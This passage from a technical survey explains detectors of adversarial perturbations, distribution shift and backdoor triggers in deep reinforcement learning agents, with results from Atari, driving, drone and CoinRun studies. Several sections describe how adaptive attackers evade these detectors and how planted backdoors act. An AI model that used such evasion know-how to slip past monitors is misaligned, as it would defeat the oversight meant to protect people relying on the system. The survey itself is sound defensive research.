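If the cost is close to linear around $o$, this change is approximately $\nabla_o J\cdot\eta$. When the noise in each input number is independent and normal with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, this product is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_o J\rVert$. The typical size of the score is therefore proportional to the length of the gradient, so the score tends to be unusually large at observations where the policy is unusually sensitive.

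One draw of noise gives only a rough estimate of the gradient's length. Suppose an attack tripled that length, and a two-sided threshold flagged 1% of clean steps. If the linear approximation held exactly and all clean gradients had the same length, the detector would catch only 39% of attacked steps, because many draws point in directions where the cost hardly changes.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that the score often did better than this reasoning suggests, because its mean also differed between clean and attacked observations. The mean would be zero everywhere if the cost were linear, but the second-order term of the expansion can produce this difference, since its average is $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$ times the sum of the cost's curvatures along all the input axes. The first-order score therefore already responds to curvature, though only to a sum over thousands of directions.

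### The second-order score

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost with respect to the input numbers, describes the curvature of the cost at a point. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, is the curvature in the direction where the cost bends downwards most. Computing the Hessian at every step would be too slow, because a standard Atari input of four frames with 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 numbers, so the matrix has about 800 million entries.

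Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen instead measure the bend along a single direction, which they take from the gradient. At each step the detector does the following:

1. Evaluate the policy at $o$, note the preferred action $a^*$, and compute $J(o,a^*)$.
2. Compute the gradient $g=\nabla_o J(o,a^*)$.
3. Set the step $\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)/\lVert g\rVert_2$.
4. Evaluate the policy at $o+\eta$ and compute the score
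$$\mathcal{L}(o)=J(o+\eta,a^*)-\big[J(o,a^*)+g\cdot\eta\big].$$
5. Raise an alarm if $\mathcal{L}(o)$ is more than $t$ standard deviations from its mean over a clean run, where $t$ gives the desired FPR.

This takes one gradient and two policy evaluations per step. The bracketed term is the linear prediction of the cost, so the score is the error of that prediction. For a smooth cost, the score is approximately $\tfrac12\eta^\top H\eta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. A negative score means that the cost rose less than the gradient predicted.

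Suppose a policy has two actions, observes two numbers, and gives its first action a probability of 0.8. The gradient of the cost is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has a length of 1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the step is $(0.2,\,0.2)$ and the predicted rise in cost is $0.2\times0.6+0.2\times0.8=0.28$. In the clean case, the first action's lead in logits falls steadily for the first half of the step and then stops falling, while in the attacked case it falls at the same rate throughout.

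| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of $a^*$ at $o$ | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Cost at $o$ | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Predicted cost at $o+\eta$ | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| Probability of $a^*$ at $o+\eta$ | 0.665 | 0.497 |
| Actual cost at $o+\eta$ | 0.408 | 0.700 |
| Score $\mathcal{L}$ | −0.095 | 0.197 |

If clean scores had a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the attacked observation would lie almost five standard deviations above the mean, while the clean one would be close to it. The two observations have identical gradients, so gradient length could not distinguish them.

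Dividing by $\lVert g\rVert_2$ also makes the step longer where the gradient is shorter. In the two-action example, raising the probability of the preferred action from 0.80 to 0.98, with the slope of the logits unchanged, would shrink the gradient to a tenth of its length and make the step ten times longer. The score therefore depends on the policy's confidence as well as the shape of the cost, so a clean observation could produce an unusual score if the agent is unusually confident there.

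### Why an attacked observation should bend less

The argument for the second-order score is that the attacker has already optimised the observation. Suppose the attacker wants the action in $\tau$ and looks for an input that makes this action cheap while staying close to the true observation $o_0$. This amounts to minimising

$$f(o)=J(o,\tau)+D(o),$$

where $D$ is a convex penalty for distance from $o_0$. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove that if $o'$ is a local minimum of $f$, and no eigenvalue of the Hessian of $D$ exceeds $c$, then $\lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2 J(o',\tau))\ge -c$.

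The proof is short. At a local minimum, $f$ cannot bend downwards in any direction. Let $v$ be the unit vector along which $J$ bends downwards most. Then

$$0\;\le\; v^\top\nabla^2 f(o')\,v\;=\;v^\top\nabla^2 J(o',\tau)\,v+v^\top\nabla^2 D(o')\,v\;\le\;\lambda_{\min}+c,$$

and subtracting $c$ gives the result. If $J$ bent down more sharply than the penalty bends up, the attacker could have reduced the total by moving further along $v$, so the search would not have stopped there.

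The same minimum also explains the detector's choice of direction. The gradient of $f$ is zero at $o'$, so $\nabla J=-\nabla D$ there. With the penalty $D(o)=\tfrac c2\lVert o-o_0\rVert^2$, $\nabla J$ points from the attacked observation straight to the true one. The detector uses only the signs of the gradient, so it does not step exactly in that direction, but it still tends to move back towards an input where the policy preferred a different action.

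No such argument applies to a clean observation. Training adjusts the network's weights over many observations but never adjusts an observation to suit the weights, so nothing prevents strong downward bends there. This doesn't prove that clean observations have such bends, but in the games Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested, clean scores clustered at negative values and attacked scores were clearly higher.

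### How well the proof fits the detector

The proof concerns the action the attacker wants, but the detector computes the cost of the action the policy prefers. These are the same action only if the attack succeeds. If it fails, the policy still prefers its original action, and the proposition does not apply to the score. This matters little when the agent always takes its top action, because a failed perturbation then does not change what the agent does at that step. Untargeted attacks fit the proof less well even when they succeed, because they only increase the cost of the original action and do not minimise the cost of any particular replacement.

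Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks may not reach a local minimum of $f$. They argue that FGSM and its variants implicitly solve a similar problem, since a limit on the size of the perturbation acts like a distance penalty. But FGSM moves almost every pixel to that limit, which puts the result in a corner of the allowed region. A corner can be the best permitted point just because every allowed move away from it would increase the cost function. The cost function may have any curvature there, so the bound doesn't follow.

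The network itself raises a deeper problem, which Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen do not discuss. What follows is an independent derivation and not one of their results. Atari networks normally use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function $w_a^\top o+b_a$. The cost there is

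$$J(o,a^*)=\log\sum_b e^{\,w_b^\top o+b_b}-\big(w_{a^*}^\top o+b_{a^*}\big),$$

and its Hessian is

$$\nabla^2 J=\sum_b\pi(b\mid o)\,(w_b-\bar w)(w_b-\bar w)^\top,\qquad \bar w=\sum_b\pi(b\mid o)\,w_b.$$

This is the covariance matrix of the weight vectors $w_b$ under the policy's probabilities, so it has no negative eigenvalues. The cost is therefore convex within every region, at both clean and attacked observations, and the proposition's lower bound of $-c$ holds automatically.

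A convex function never falls below its tangent, so a step that stays inside one region cannot give a negative score. The negative scores on clean observations must come from steps that cross into other regions, where the logits have different slopes, as in the numerical example when the lead stops falling halfway. In a ReLU network, the detector thus measures how the slopes change over a distance of $\lVert\eta\rVert$, not the curvature at the observation itself. If $\varepsilon$ were small enough for every step to stay in its region, no score would be negative, and much of the gap that the detector uses would disappear.

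The proposition might still hold approximately if the cost is averaged over a neighbourhood that contains many regions. An attacker who takes steps of finite size probably responds to something like that average. This approximate version would preserve the intuition behind the detector, but it would need a separate proof.

### Detection rates in Atari games

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen trained agents with double DQN, a variant of DQN that overestimates Q-values less, on seven Atari games: Riverraid, RoadRunner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. They applied six attacks. Two of these, MI-FGSM and Nesterov momentum, repeat FGSM-like steps and carry part of each step over into the next. They set each detector's FPR to 1%. The table gives the average TPR over the seven games, with the lowest and highest values for a single game in brackets.

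| Attack | Second-order score | First-order score | Odds-ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.998 (0.994–1.0) | 0.771 (0.413–0.990) | 0.619 (0.264–0.911) |
| MI-FGSM | 0.983 (0.910–1.0) | 0.815 (0.470–0.991) | 0.685 (0.499–0.929) |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.964 (0.865–1.0) | 0.805 (0.574–0.997) | 0.712 (0.517–0.925) |
| DeepFool | 0.929 (0.860–0.996) | 0.770 (0.268–0.936) | 0.435 (0.234–0.611) |
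| Carlini-Wagner | 0.855 (0.713–0.988) | 0.549 (0.119–0.785) | 0.036 (0.004–0.118) |
| Elastic-net | 0.800 (0.687–0.943) | 0.503 (0.212–0.743) | 0.101 (0.014–0.210) |

The second-order score was best in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack. The first-order score beat it only against Nesterov momentum in Alien, by 0.001, and in Seaquest, by 0.027. For the three FGSM-type attacks, the second-order TPR was at least 0.910 except against Nesterov momentum in Boxing, where it was 0.865.

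The theory doesn't easily explain which attacks were hardest to detect. Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net explicitly trade success against distance, so they most closely resemble the proposition's attacker, yet they were the hardest to detect. FGSM, which takes a single step instead of minimising an objective to convergence, was the easiest. The proposition partly explains this, since its guarantee is weaker when the distance penalty curves more sharply relative to the attack's other term, as it may in attacks that seek the smallest possible change. Larger perturbations may also be easier to detect simply because they make the observation more unusual. The detection rates support using the score in practice, but they don't confirm that it works for the reason the proposition gives.

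The odds-ratio test did far worse on Atari games than on photographs. It caught 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 but at most 11.8% of Carlini-Wagner observations in any Atari game, partly because of the stricter FPR. Another likely reason is that several actions in a game are often almost equally good, whereas a photograph usually has one correct class. Noise can therefore change which of two actions the policy prefers even at a clean observation, so the thresholds have to be higher.

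These rates are per observation. A threshold strict enough for whole episodes would lower the TPR by an unknown amount.

### An attacker who knows the detector

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tested perturbations they had optimised to keep the detector's score in its normal range. Perturbations that were harder to detect were also less likely to change the agent's action, so the study considered only attacks that kept at least 90% of their impact on the agent's performance. With the FPR still at 1%, the TPR was as follows.

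| Game | Second-order score | First-order score |
|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 0.650 | 0.346 |
| RoadRunner | 0.849 | 0.348 |
| Alien | 0.445 | 0.351 |
| Seaquest | 0.381 | 0.193 |
| Boxing | 0.710 | 0.621 |
| Pong | 0.712 | 0.325 |
| Robotank | 0.657 | 0.097 |

The second-order average fell from 0.855 against the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack to 0.629. If detections were independent, even the lowest TPR, 0.381, would give a 91% chance of at least one alarm within five attacked steps. An attacker who needs only one or two well-timed steps would often escape detection, and so might one willing to give up more than a tenth of the attack's effect.

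These numbers come from one determined search by the second-order score's own inventors, and the history of the odds-ratio test suggests that other attackers might do better. Roth and colleagues had also tested the odds-ratio test against attackers who knew their defence, and reported TPRs of 71.4% to 81.3% with FPRs of 2.8% to 4.5%. Other researchers later found a stronger attack. When Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen used it on six of the Atari games, the odds-ratio test's TPR fell to between 0.6% and 1.6%, about the same as its FPR. The second-order score kept a TPR of 86.3% to 98.8% against that attack, but the attack's designers had built it to defeat a different detector.

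### Policies with different training

The agents in these experiments had ordinary training. Many methods for making agents robust change the quantities that gradient scores measure. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes work that trains policies to give similar action probabilities for neighbouring observations. An engineer who deploys such a policy has to recalibrate the detector, and the scores may no longer separate clean observations from attacked ones.

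Training a policy to be smooth does not guarantee that its gradient will be small in every state. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the length of the gradient of the same cost at every state an agent visited. In RoadRunner and Freeway, this length varied much more for adversarially trained agents than for ordinary ones, with sudden jumps in sensitivity. If the clean scores varied as much, a threshold of $t$ standard deviations would be further from the mean and more attacks would go undetected. Occasional very short gradients could also produce extreme clean scores, because the second-order step is inversely proportional to the gradient's length.

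Adversarial training also changes which parts of the image matter. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), Korkmaz set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how much the resulting choice of action lowered the Q-value. In Pong, the ordinary agent's sensitivity was as spread out as if about 2,500 pixels shared it equally, compared with about four for the adversarially trained agent. Attacks still worked on the adversarially trained agents at perturbation sizes their training was supposed to protect against, but the smallest successful perturbations had shifted towards broad, smooth patterns. The second-order score moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the same amount, so if the gradient were similarly concentrated, most of the step would go to pixels that hardly affect the decision.

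Reinforcement learning may alter gradients even without adversarial training. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers either with supervision or by rewarding correct guesses. On CIFAR-10, the average length of the input gradient was 2.16 with supervised training and 1.95 with reinforcement learning. The networks differed more in how the gradient's direction changed during a PGD attack. Successive gradients pointed in similar directions in the supervised network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and in slightly opposing directions in the reward-trained network, with a similarity of about −0.2.

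This made the gradient a poor guide to the inputs that fool the reward-trained classifier, so the classifier looked more robust than it was. Its accuracy under PGD was 56%, compared with 5% for the supervised network. Under a stronger set of attacks, the accuracies were 16.7% and 15.4% respectively, and perturbations computed on the supervised network reduced the reward-trained classifier's accuracy to 8.3%.

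A detector that follows the gradient could face the same difficulty. If the gradient's direction changes within a short distance, a linear prediction fails at clean observations too, and the scores become noisier. An attacker, however, can avoid using the victim's gradient by taking a perturbation from another network. Zou and colleagues studied single guesses about images, and half of the guesses were random during training. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's high detection rates show that at least double DQN agents have usable gradients. The concern is more relevant to agents trained with policy gradients, as Zou and colleagues' were.

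The theory also does not cover perturbations that an attacker has not fitted to the current observation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) found that the directions to which Atari agents are most sensitive are correlated between states and even between games. A perturbation computed for another state can therefore do harm without being a local minimum near the current one, and the proposition gives no reason to expect its score to stand out.

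### Continuous actions

The second-order score does not transfer directly to an agent that outputs a continuous command, such as a throttle setting. These policies often produce a normal distribution with mean $\mu(o)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The natural equivalent of the preferred action is the mean, and if $\sigma$ is constant, its cost at a nearby observation $o'$ is

$$J(o',\mu(o))=\frac{\lVert\mu(o')-\mu(o)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

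This is lowest at $o'=o$, so the gradient there is zero and gives the detector no direction to follow. The first-order score is still usable because random noise changes the mean, and the score then measures how far the command moves.

Choosing one random action as the target would restore a gradient, but the result would depend on which action was drawn. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, similarly object that attacks on individual sampled actions may hardly affect the policy's overall distribution. They replace the usual loss with the Bhattacharyya distance, which increases as two distributions overlap less. A detector could use this distance to compare the policy's output before and after adding noise. But the distance also has zero gradient at the original observation, so the detector would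 again need a random step.

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) detects attacks on the depth images of a simulated drone that controls its forward speed and rate of turn. The attacks reduced the share of obstacle courses the drone completed from 97% to 35%. The detectors use SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to the output and are computed by passing differences from reference inputs backwards through the network. A convolutional network that examined five consecutive maps of these values reached an accuracy of 80%. A recurrent network that used values from a small internal layer over ten steps reached 91%, and it ran faster because it needed only 48 values per step instead of 163,840.

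Unlike the scores of Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, both networks learned from labelled attacks, so their accuracy may fall when the attack changes. An accuracy of 91% is also too low for an alarm on a long flight. If errors were equally common on clean and attacked windows, 9% of clean windows would raise a false alarm. The drone in this design stops whenever the detector reports an attack.

### Natural changes to the image

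Ordinary disturbances can harm an agent as much as a computed attack. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) measured how much of an agent's score above the game's minimum each disturbance removed. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees removed 99.7%, compared with 98.2% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. In JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast removed 91.3%, compared with 45.1% for the same attack.

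Adversarial training often made agents more fragile to these disturbances. Some increases in brightness that hardly affected an ordinary agent destroyed the score of an adversarially trained one. There were exceptions, such as BankHeist, where blurring removed 98.3% of the ordinary agent's score but only 0.3% of the score of one of the two adversarially trained agents.

Nobody optimises a rotation or a blur against the policy, so the argument about local minima doesn't predict a higher second-order score. The score could still change in either direction, because the policy wasn't trained on such images. The two-sided alarm would catch a large change, but Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen report TPRs only for computed attacks.

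The direction of the gradient does respond to natural changes. In the 2024 study, Korkmaz collected gradients over ten episodes and found the single direction that best summarises them. She then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the direction from a second set of episodes fits the gradients from the first. The table compares a second clean run with three kinds of altered run.

| Second set of episodes | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
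|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.992 | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.493 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.950 | 0.284 | 0.162 | 0.041 |
| Blurring | 0.266 | 0.095 | 0.250 | 0.085 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.906 | 0.388 | 0.244 | 0.493 |

Blurring changed the direction strongly in every game, and in Freeway far more than the attack did. Compression artefacts changed it in three games, but not detectably in Pong. Even between two clean runs of Pong, the directions had a similarity of only 0.493, so an engineer would have to measure this natural variation separately for each game. The comparison also uses whole sets of episodes, so it is better suited to detecting a lasting camera fault than to stopping an attack in progress.

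Gradient scores are even less informative when the dynamics change but the observations stay accurate, because the scores can change only after the new dynamics have brought the agent into unfamiliar situations. Detectors that model what follows each action can respond before then. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared fifteen detectors in six environments, and a detector of this kind had the highest average AUROC, 0.958.

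## Action probabilities, uncertainty estimates and hidden activations

A policy's action probabilities give some indication of its confidence at every step, and a detector can read them without computing gradients. If the policy spreads its probability over many actions, it may never have learned to handle the observation. Other detectors look for signs of unfamiliar observations in a set of value estimates, the network's hidden activations, or a separate model of the agent's normal behaviour.

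### Entropy as a measure of confidence

The entropy of a policy at an observation $o$ is

$$H(o)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\log\pi(a\mid o).$$

The entropy of the policy's action distribution is zero when one action has all the probability, and largest when every action is equally likely. With four actions and natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.39. Here are four invented cases for the lunar lander.

| Situation | Do nothing | Left engine | Main engine | Right engine | Entropy |
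|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one clear choice | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Familiar, two equally good choices | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| Successful attack | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

A threshold of 1.0 would flag only the unfamiliar observation. The attack has switched off an engine the lander needs, but the entropy is the same as in the first case because it does not depend on which action has which probability.

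Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, used policy entropy as a detector, called PEOC. They reasoned that good behaviour is mostly not random, so training should lower the entropy at the states an agent encounters and leave it higher elsewhere. PEOC is a one-class detector, so it needs no examples of abnormal states.

They tested it in CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, in which the agent must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained 40 PPO agents on four levels each for 2.5 million steps and ran the detection test on the eight that converged on the maximum return. For each of these eight, they counted about 10,000 steps from its training levels as familiar and about 10,000 from newly generated levels as unfamiliar.

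The median AUROC was 0.63 for the final policy, but 0.74 for a copy saved after the first training update. An autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each image and uses the reconstruction error as its score, reached 0.65. Two detectors that learn by generating artificial outliers reached 0.69 and 0.65.

The reasoning behind PEOC does not easily explain why the barely trained copy did better. Entropy on the training levels did fall during training, so the final policy should have separated the two kinds of state best. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the early network contains general visual features, which later training replaces with features that matter for reward. If so, the early copy works as a novelty detector for images, and its entropy is a poor measure of the deployed policy's confidence. An engineer would also have to keep that copy and run it beside the agent.

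An AUROC of 0.74 is also too low for an alarm that needs a low false-positive rate. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar steps were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar steps would catch only about 8% of unfamiliar ones. The detector with the best median AUROC is not always the most useful one. For one of the eight agents, the autoencoder caught more than 40% of unfamiliar steps with no false positives.

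Part of the overlap may come from the labels, because a new CoinRun level can contain scenes much like those in the training levels. A policy that has learned to jump over one gap may rightly be confident at another. Sedlmeier and colleagues leave open how PEOC behaves when a policy generalises well. Müller, Illium and colleagues, who include several of PEOC's inventors, later compared it to the simplest baseline in image classification, the entropy of a classifier's softmax output, in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

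Some familiar states should have high entropy. When the ball in Pong is moving away from the agent's paddle, most actions are about equally good, so the detection threshold has to be high enough not to flag these states. PPO training also often includes an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, which further raises the policy's entropy on clean inputs.

Adversarial perturbations differ in how they affect the entropy of the policy's action distribution. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack usually leave the top two actions nearly tied. If only two actions are plausible, a tie has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which would stand out in an agent that is normally confident. PGD with a large perturbation budget can make the policy as confident in the wrong action as it was in the right one. An attacker who knows that a detector uses an entropy threshold can aim for that outcome directly.

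### Disagreement between value estimates

A DQN outputs Q-values, not action probabilities, so PEOC does not apply to it directly. One alternative is to obtain several estimates of each Q-value and measure their variance. Suppose five estimates of the chosen action's value are 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 at one observation, and 4, 8, 9, 13 and 16 at another. Both sets have a mean of 10, but their variances are 0.02 and 17.2. Training brings the estimates closer together where there is data, but they can differ elsewhere.

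This disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent gathers more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, so more data does not reduce it. For example, a slot machine's next payout is still uncertain after a million pulls. A detector that confused the two would raise false alarms in familiar situations with random outcomes.

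Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of estimating uncertainty. A bootstrap network has ten output heads on shared hidden layers, and each head trains on a different random part of the data. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units in a single network, so ten passes over the same observation give ten different answers. The agents learned to travel from the left half of a 12-by-4 grid to a target in the right half. The researchers then tested them with the start and target sides swapped.

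The bootstrap networks had higher average uncertainty in the swapped grid throughout 10,000 training episodes. Adding a fixed random network to each head's output, which helps to keep the heads different, widened the gap. The dropout networks were unreliable. They sometimes gave the swapped grid higher uncertainty early on but lower uncertainty later. These are averages over whole episodes and 30 evaluation runs, so the uncertainties at individual steps could overlap even where the averages do not.

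Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a threshold to create UBOOD. They tested it in a gridworld and a continuous environment, modifying each by increasing amounts. The bootstrap versions classified states more accurately as the environment moved further from training, and higher uncertainty correlated with lower returns. A version of dropout that learns its own dropout rates failed again.

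UBOOD's threshold is one standard deviation above the mean uncertainty on the training data. If the scores were normally distributed, it would flag about 16% of familiar steps, or 160 in a 1,000-step episode. New observations from the same environment might exceed the threshold even more often, because the network was trained on the data used to set it. Calibrating on whole clean episodes would reduce these false alarms but miss milder changes.

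Both studies used deterministic environments, where separating the two kinds of uncertainty is easier, and neither tested attacks on an agent. The shared hidden layers may be a weakness against attacks, because a perturbation that distorts them could move all ten heads in the same direction and leave their variance low. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares dropout and ensembles with a third method, Monte Carlo DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of whole units.

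### Distance from normal activations

Hidden activations can change without affecting the output. A typical policy network multiplies the activations of its last hidden layer by a matrix of weights to get one number per action. With 512 activations and six actions, the activations can move in at least 506 independent directions without changing any of these numbers. An attack that leaves the policy confident in a wrong action may still move the activations along some of these directions.

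To detect this, an engineer records the activations $z$ over clean runs and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new observation is

$$D^2=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean activations vary little. For example, two activations might each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$ are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but $D^2$ is 4.2 for the first and 80 for the second, because the activations normally rise and fall together. If the activations are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution and exceeds 9.2 for 1% of clean observations, so a detector with that threshold would flag only the second point.

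*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later retitled *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applies this to the last hidden layer. It fits a separate normal distribution for each action, since observations that call for different actions tend to form different clusters. In experiments on six Atari games, the paper reports effective detection of random, adversarial and out-of-distribution (unlike those in training) observations.

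The chi-squared threshold assumes that activations are normally distributed. ReLU activations fit this assumption only roughly because they are never negative and are often exactly zero, so a percentile of the clean distances is a safer threshold. Actions the agent seldom takes may also provide too little data, because the framework needs a covariance matrix for each action, and a matrix for 512 activations has no inverse unless it is estimated from at least 513 observations.

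Calibration data can also contain unnoticed abnormal observations, and the paper tests contamination of 1% and 10%. These observations inflate the estimate of normal variation, which makes abnormal values harder to detect. Suppose an activation's clean values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every contaminated value is 10. With 1% contamination, the estimated mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so a value of 10 is still 7 standard deviations from the mean. With 10% contamination, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3.1, so a value of 10 is less than 3 standard deviations from the mean.

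The framework's robust version guards against this with the minimum covariance determinant. This method searches for the most compact subset of the recorded observations, meaning the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It then estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from that subset. In the example, it would leave out the values of 10. It might also leave out rare but legitimate situations, which would then be more likely to cause false alarms.

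Müller and colleagues object that the framework judges each observation on its own, like a traditional anomaly detector, and assumes an unrealistic attacker. Because the framework judges observations one at a time, the distance also cannot detect delayed readings.

### Off-the-shelf detectors on a driving agent

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained eleven standard anomaly detectors on the activations of every hidden layer. Their PPO agent drove on a simulated highway and observed the positions and velocities of nearby vehicles. Three PGD attacks forced it to brake constantly, accelerate constantly, or keep changing lanes. The detectors' training data contained only 500 attack-free steps, each from a different episode to avoid correlated samples.

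Eight of the eleven detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 against all three attacks, and an isolation forest had 0.99. The minimum covariance determinant reached 0.94, and a method based on histograms of single activations reached 0.90 to 0.91. Pintor and colleagues suspect that skewed distributions lowered the scores of these two methods. The covariance method may also have had too little data, with 500 samples for 512 activations.

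These figures are for the largest perturbations tested, with a Euclidean length of up to 3.0 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. If the agent observed five vehicles, the simulator's default, its observation would contain 20 numbers, and a perturbation of length 3.0 would change each by about 0.67 on average. Attacks of that size are much easier to detect than the imperceptible changes that defeat Atari agents.

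The researchers then stopped the car whenever a one-class support vector machine, one of the detectors, raised an alarm, and the attacks caused far fewer crashes. But they had set this detector's FPR at 10% of steps. Episodes lasted up to 40 steps, so if false alarms were independent, 98.5% of full-length clean episodes would contain at least one. Stopping the car that often would prevent crashes even if the detector could not recognise attacks.

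None of the attackers in this experiment tried to keep the activations normal. Other attackers may keep them nearly normal without targeting a particular detector. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its perturbed observations largely evaded two adversarial-example detectors, one of which compares an attack's effects on different layers.

### Hidden triggers and PolicyGuard

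A backdoor is a fault that someone plants in an agent before deployment. The agent plays normally until a trigger appears, then acts to lose. The trigger may be a small patch of pixels or, in a two-player game, a particular sequence of moves by the opponent. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) describes a detector that flags the individual steps at which a trigger is active. The detector uses only observations and actions and has no access to the network.

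PolicyGuard relies on a Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction a variance along with a mean. The variance is low near the training data and rises with distance from it. With a single noiseless data point at distance $d$, a starting variance of 1 and the kernel Guo and Huang use, the variance is

$$1-\exp(-d^2/\gamma^2),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades. It is 0.22 at half of $\gamma$ and 0.98 at twice $\gamma$.

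The detector works as follows:

1. Run the agent for 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in an environment known to be free of triggers.
2. Train a recurrent network to summarise each sequence of observations and actions, together with a Gaussian process that predicts the episode's final reward from the summaries.
3. At each step after deployment, join the history so far to the later part of a recorded clean episode. The model expects a complete episode, and this pseudo-trajectory supplies the missing future.
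4. Compute the variance at the current step for many pseudo-trajectories, and average the middle half of the results. At least 64 pseudo-trajectories gave the best detection.

Reward prediction is used only for training. The score is the variance, which is high when the current step does not resemble the agent's normal behaviour.

Guo and Huang present a proof that triggered steps have a higher expected variance than clean ones, but it has two weaknesses, so the case for the method depends on the experiments. First, the proof assumes that the trigger moves the summary further from all the points that represent clean behaviour, which is most of what needs proving. Second, lower similarity to every clean point doesn't guarantee a higher variance. For example, if two clean points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, a step with a similarity of 0.90 to both has a variance of 0.147, while a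 step with similarities of 0.85 and 0.60 has a variance of 0.134.

The experiments covered three Atari games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders) with pixel triggers, and four two-player games with simulated bodies, where the opponent's moves were the trigger. Guo and Huang tested two kinds of backdoor. In the learned kind, one network contains both the normal and the losing behaviour. In the hard-coded kind, a simple rule outside the network switches control to a separate losing policy when the trigger appears. The table gives the average AUROC per step.

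| Detector | Learned, pixels | Learned, opponent | Hard-coded, pixels | Hard-coded, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | – | 0.476 | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | – | 0.500 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |

STRIP, the best detector of learned pixel triggers, uses entropy in the opposite way from PEOC. It blends the input with other images and flags it if the entropy stays low, because a strong trigger keeps forcing the same output. STRIP and the other detectors designed to probe a model's response to a trigger fell to chance against hard-coded backdoors. PolicyGuard and SHINE, which model the agent's trajectories, stayed above chance. SHINE only produces a result after the episode ends, so it cannot stop an attack in progress.

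PolicyGuard's test set included only the first four steps after each trigger. The agents usually needed at least seven bad steps in a row to lose an Atari game, and ten in the two-player games, so an alarm within those four steps would leave time to intervene. False alarms are a bigger obstacle than detection speed. Against Q-Inception, a more recent backdoor attack, PolicyGuard had a TPR of 75% in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with an FPR of about 10% in both. At those rates, a four-step trigger would produce about three alarms, but a clean 200-step episode would produce about 20.

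Random noise also weakened the detector. When Guo and Huang added it to every observation, detection remained effective up to a noise magnitude of 0.2 but dropped considerably beyond that. Detection held up better in Pong and Breakout than in two of the two-player games, possibly because convolutional networks tolerate noise better. The drop makes sense because strong noise makes clean steps unfamiliar too, so high variance could come from either the noise or a trigger.

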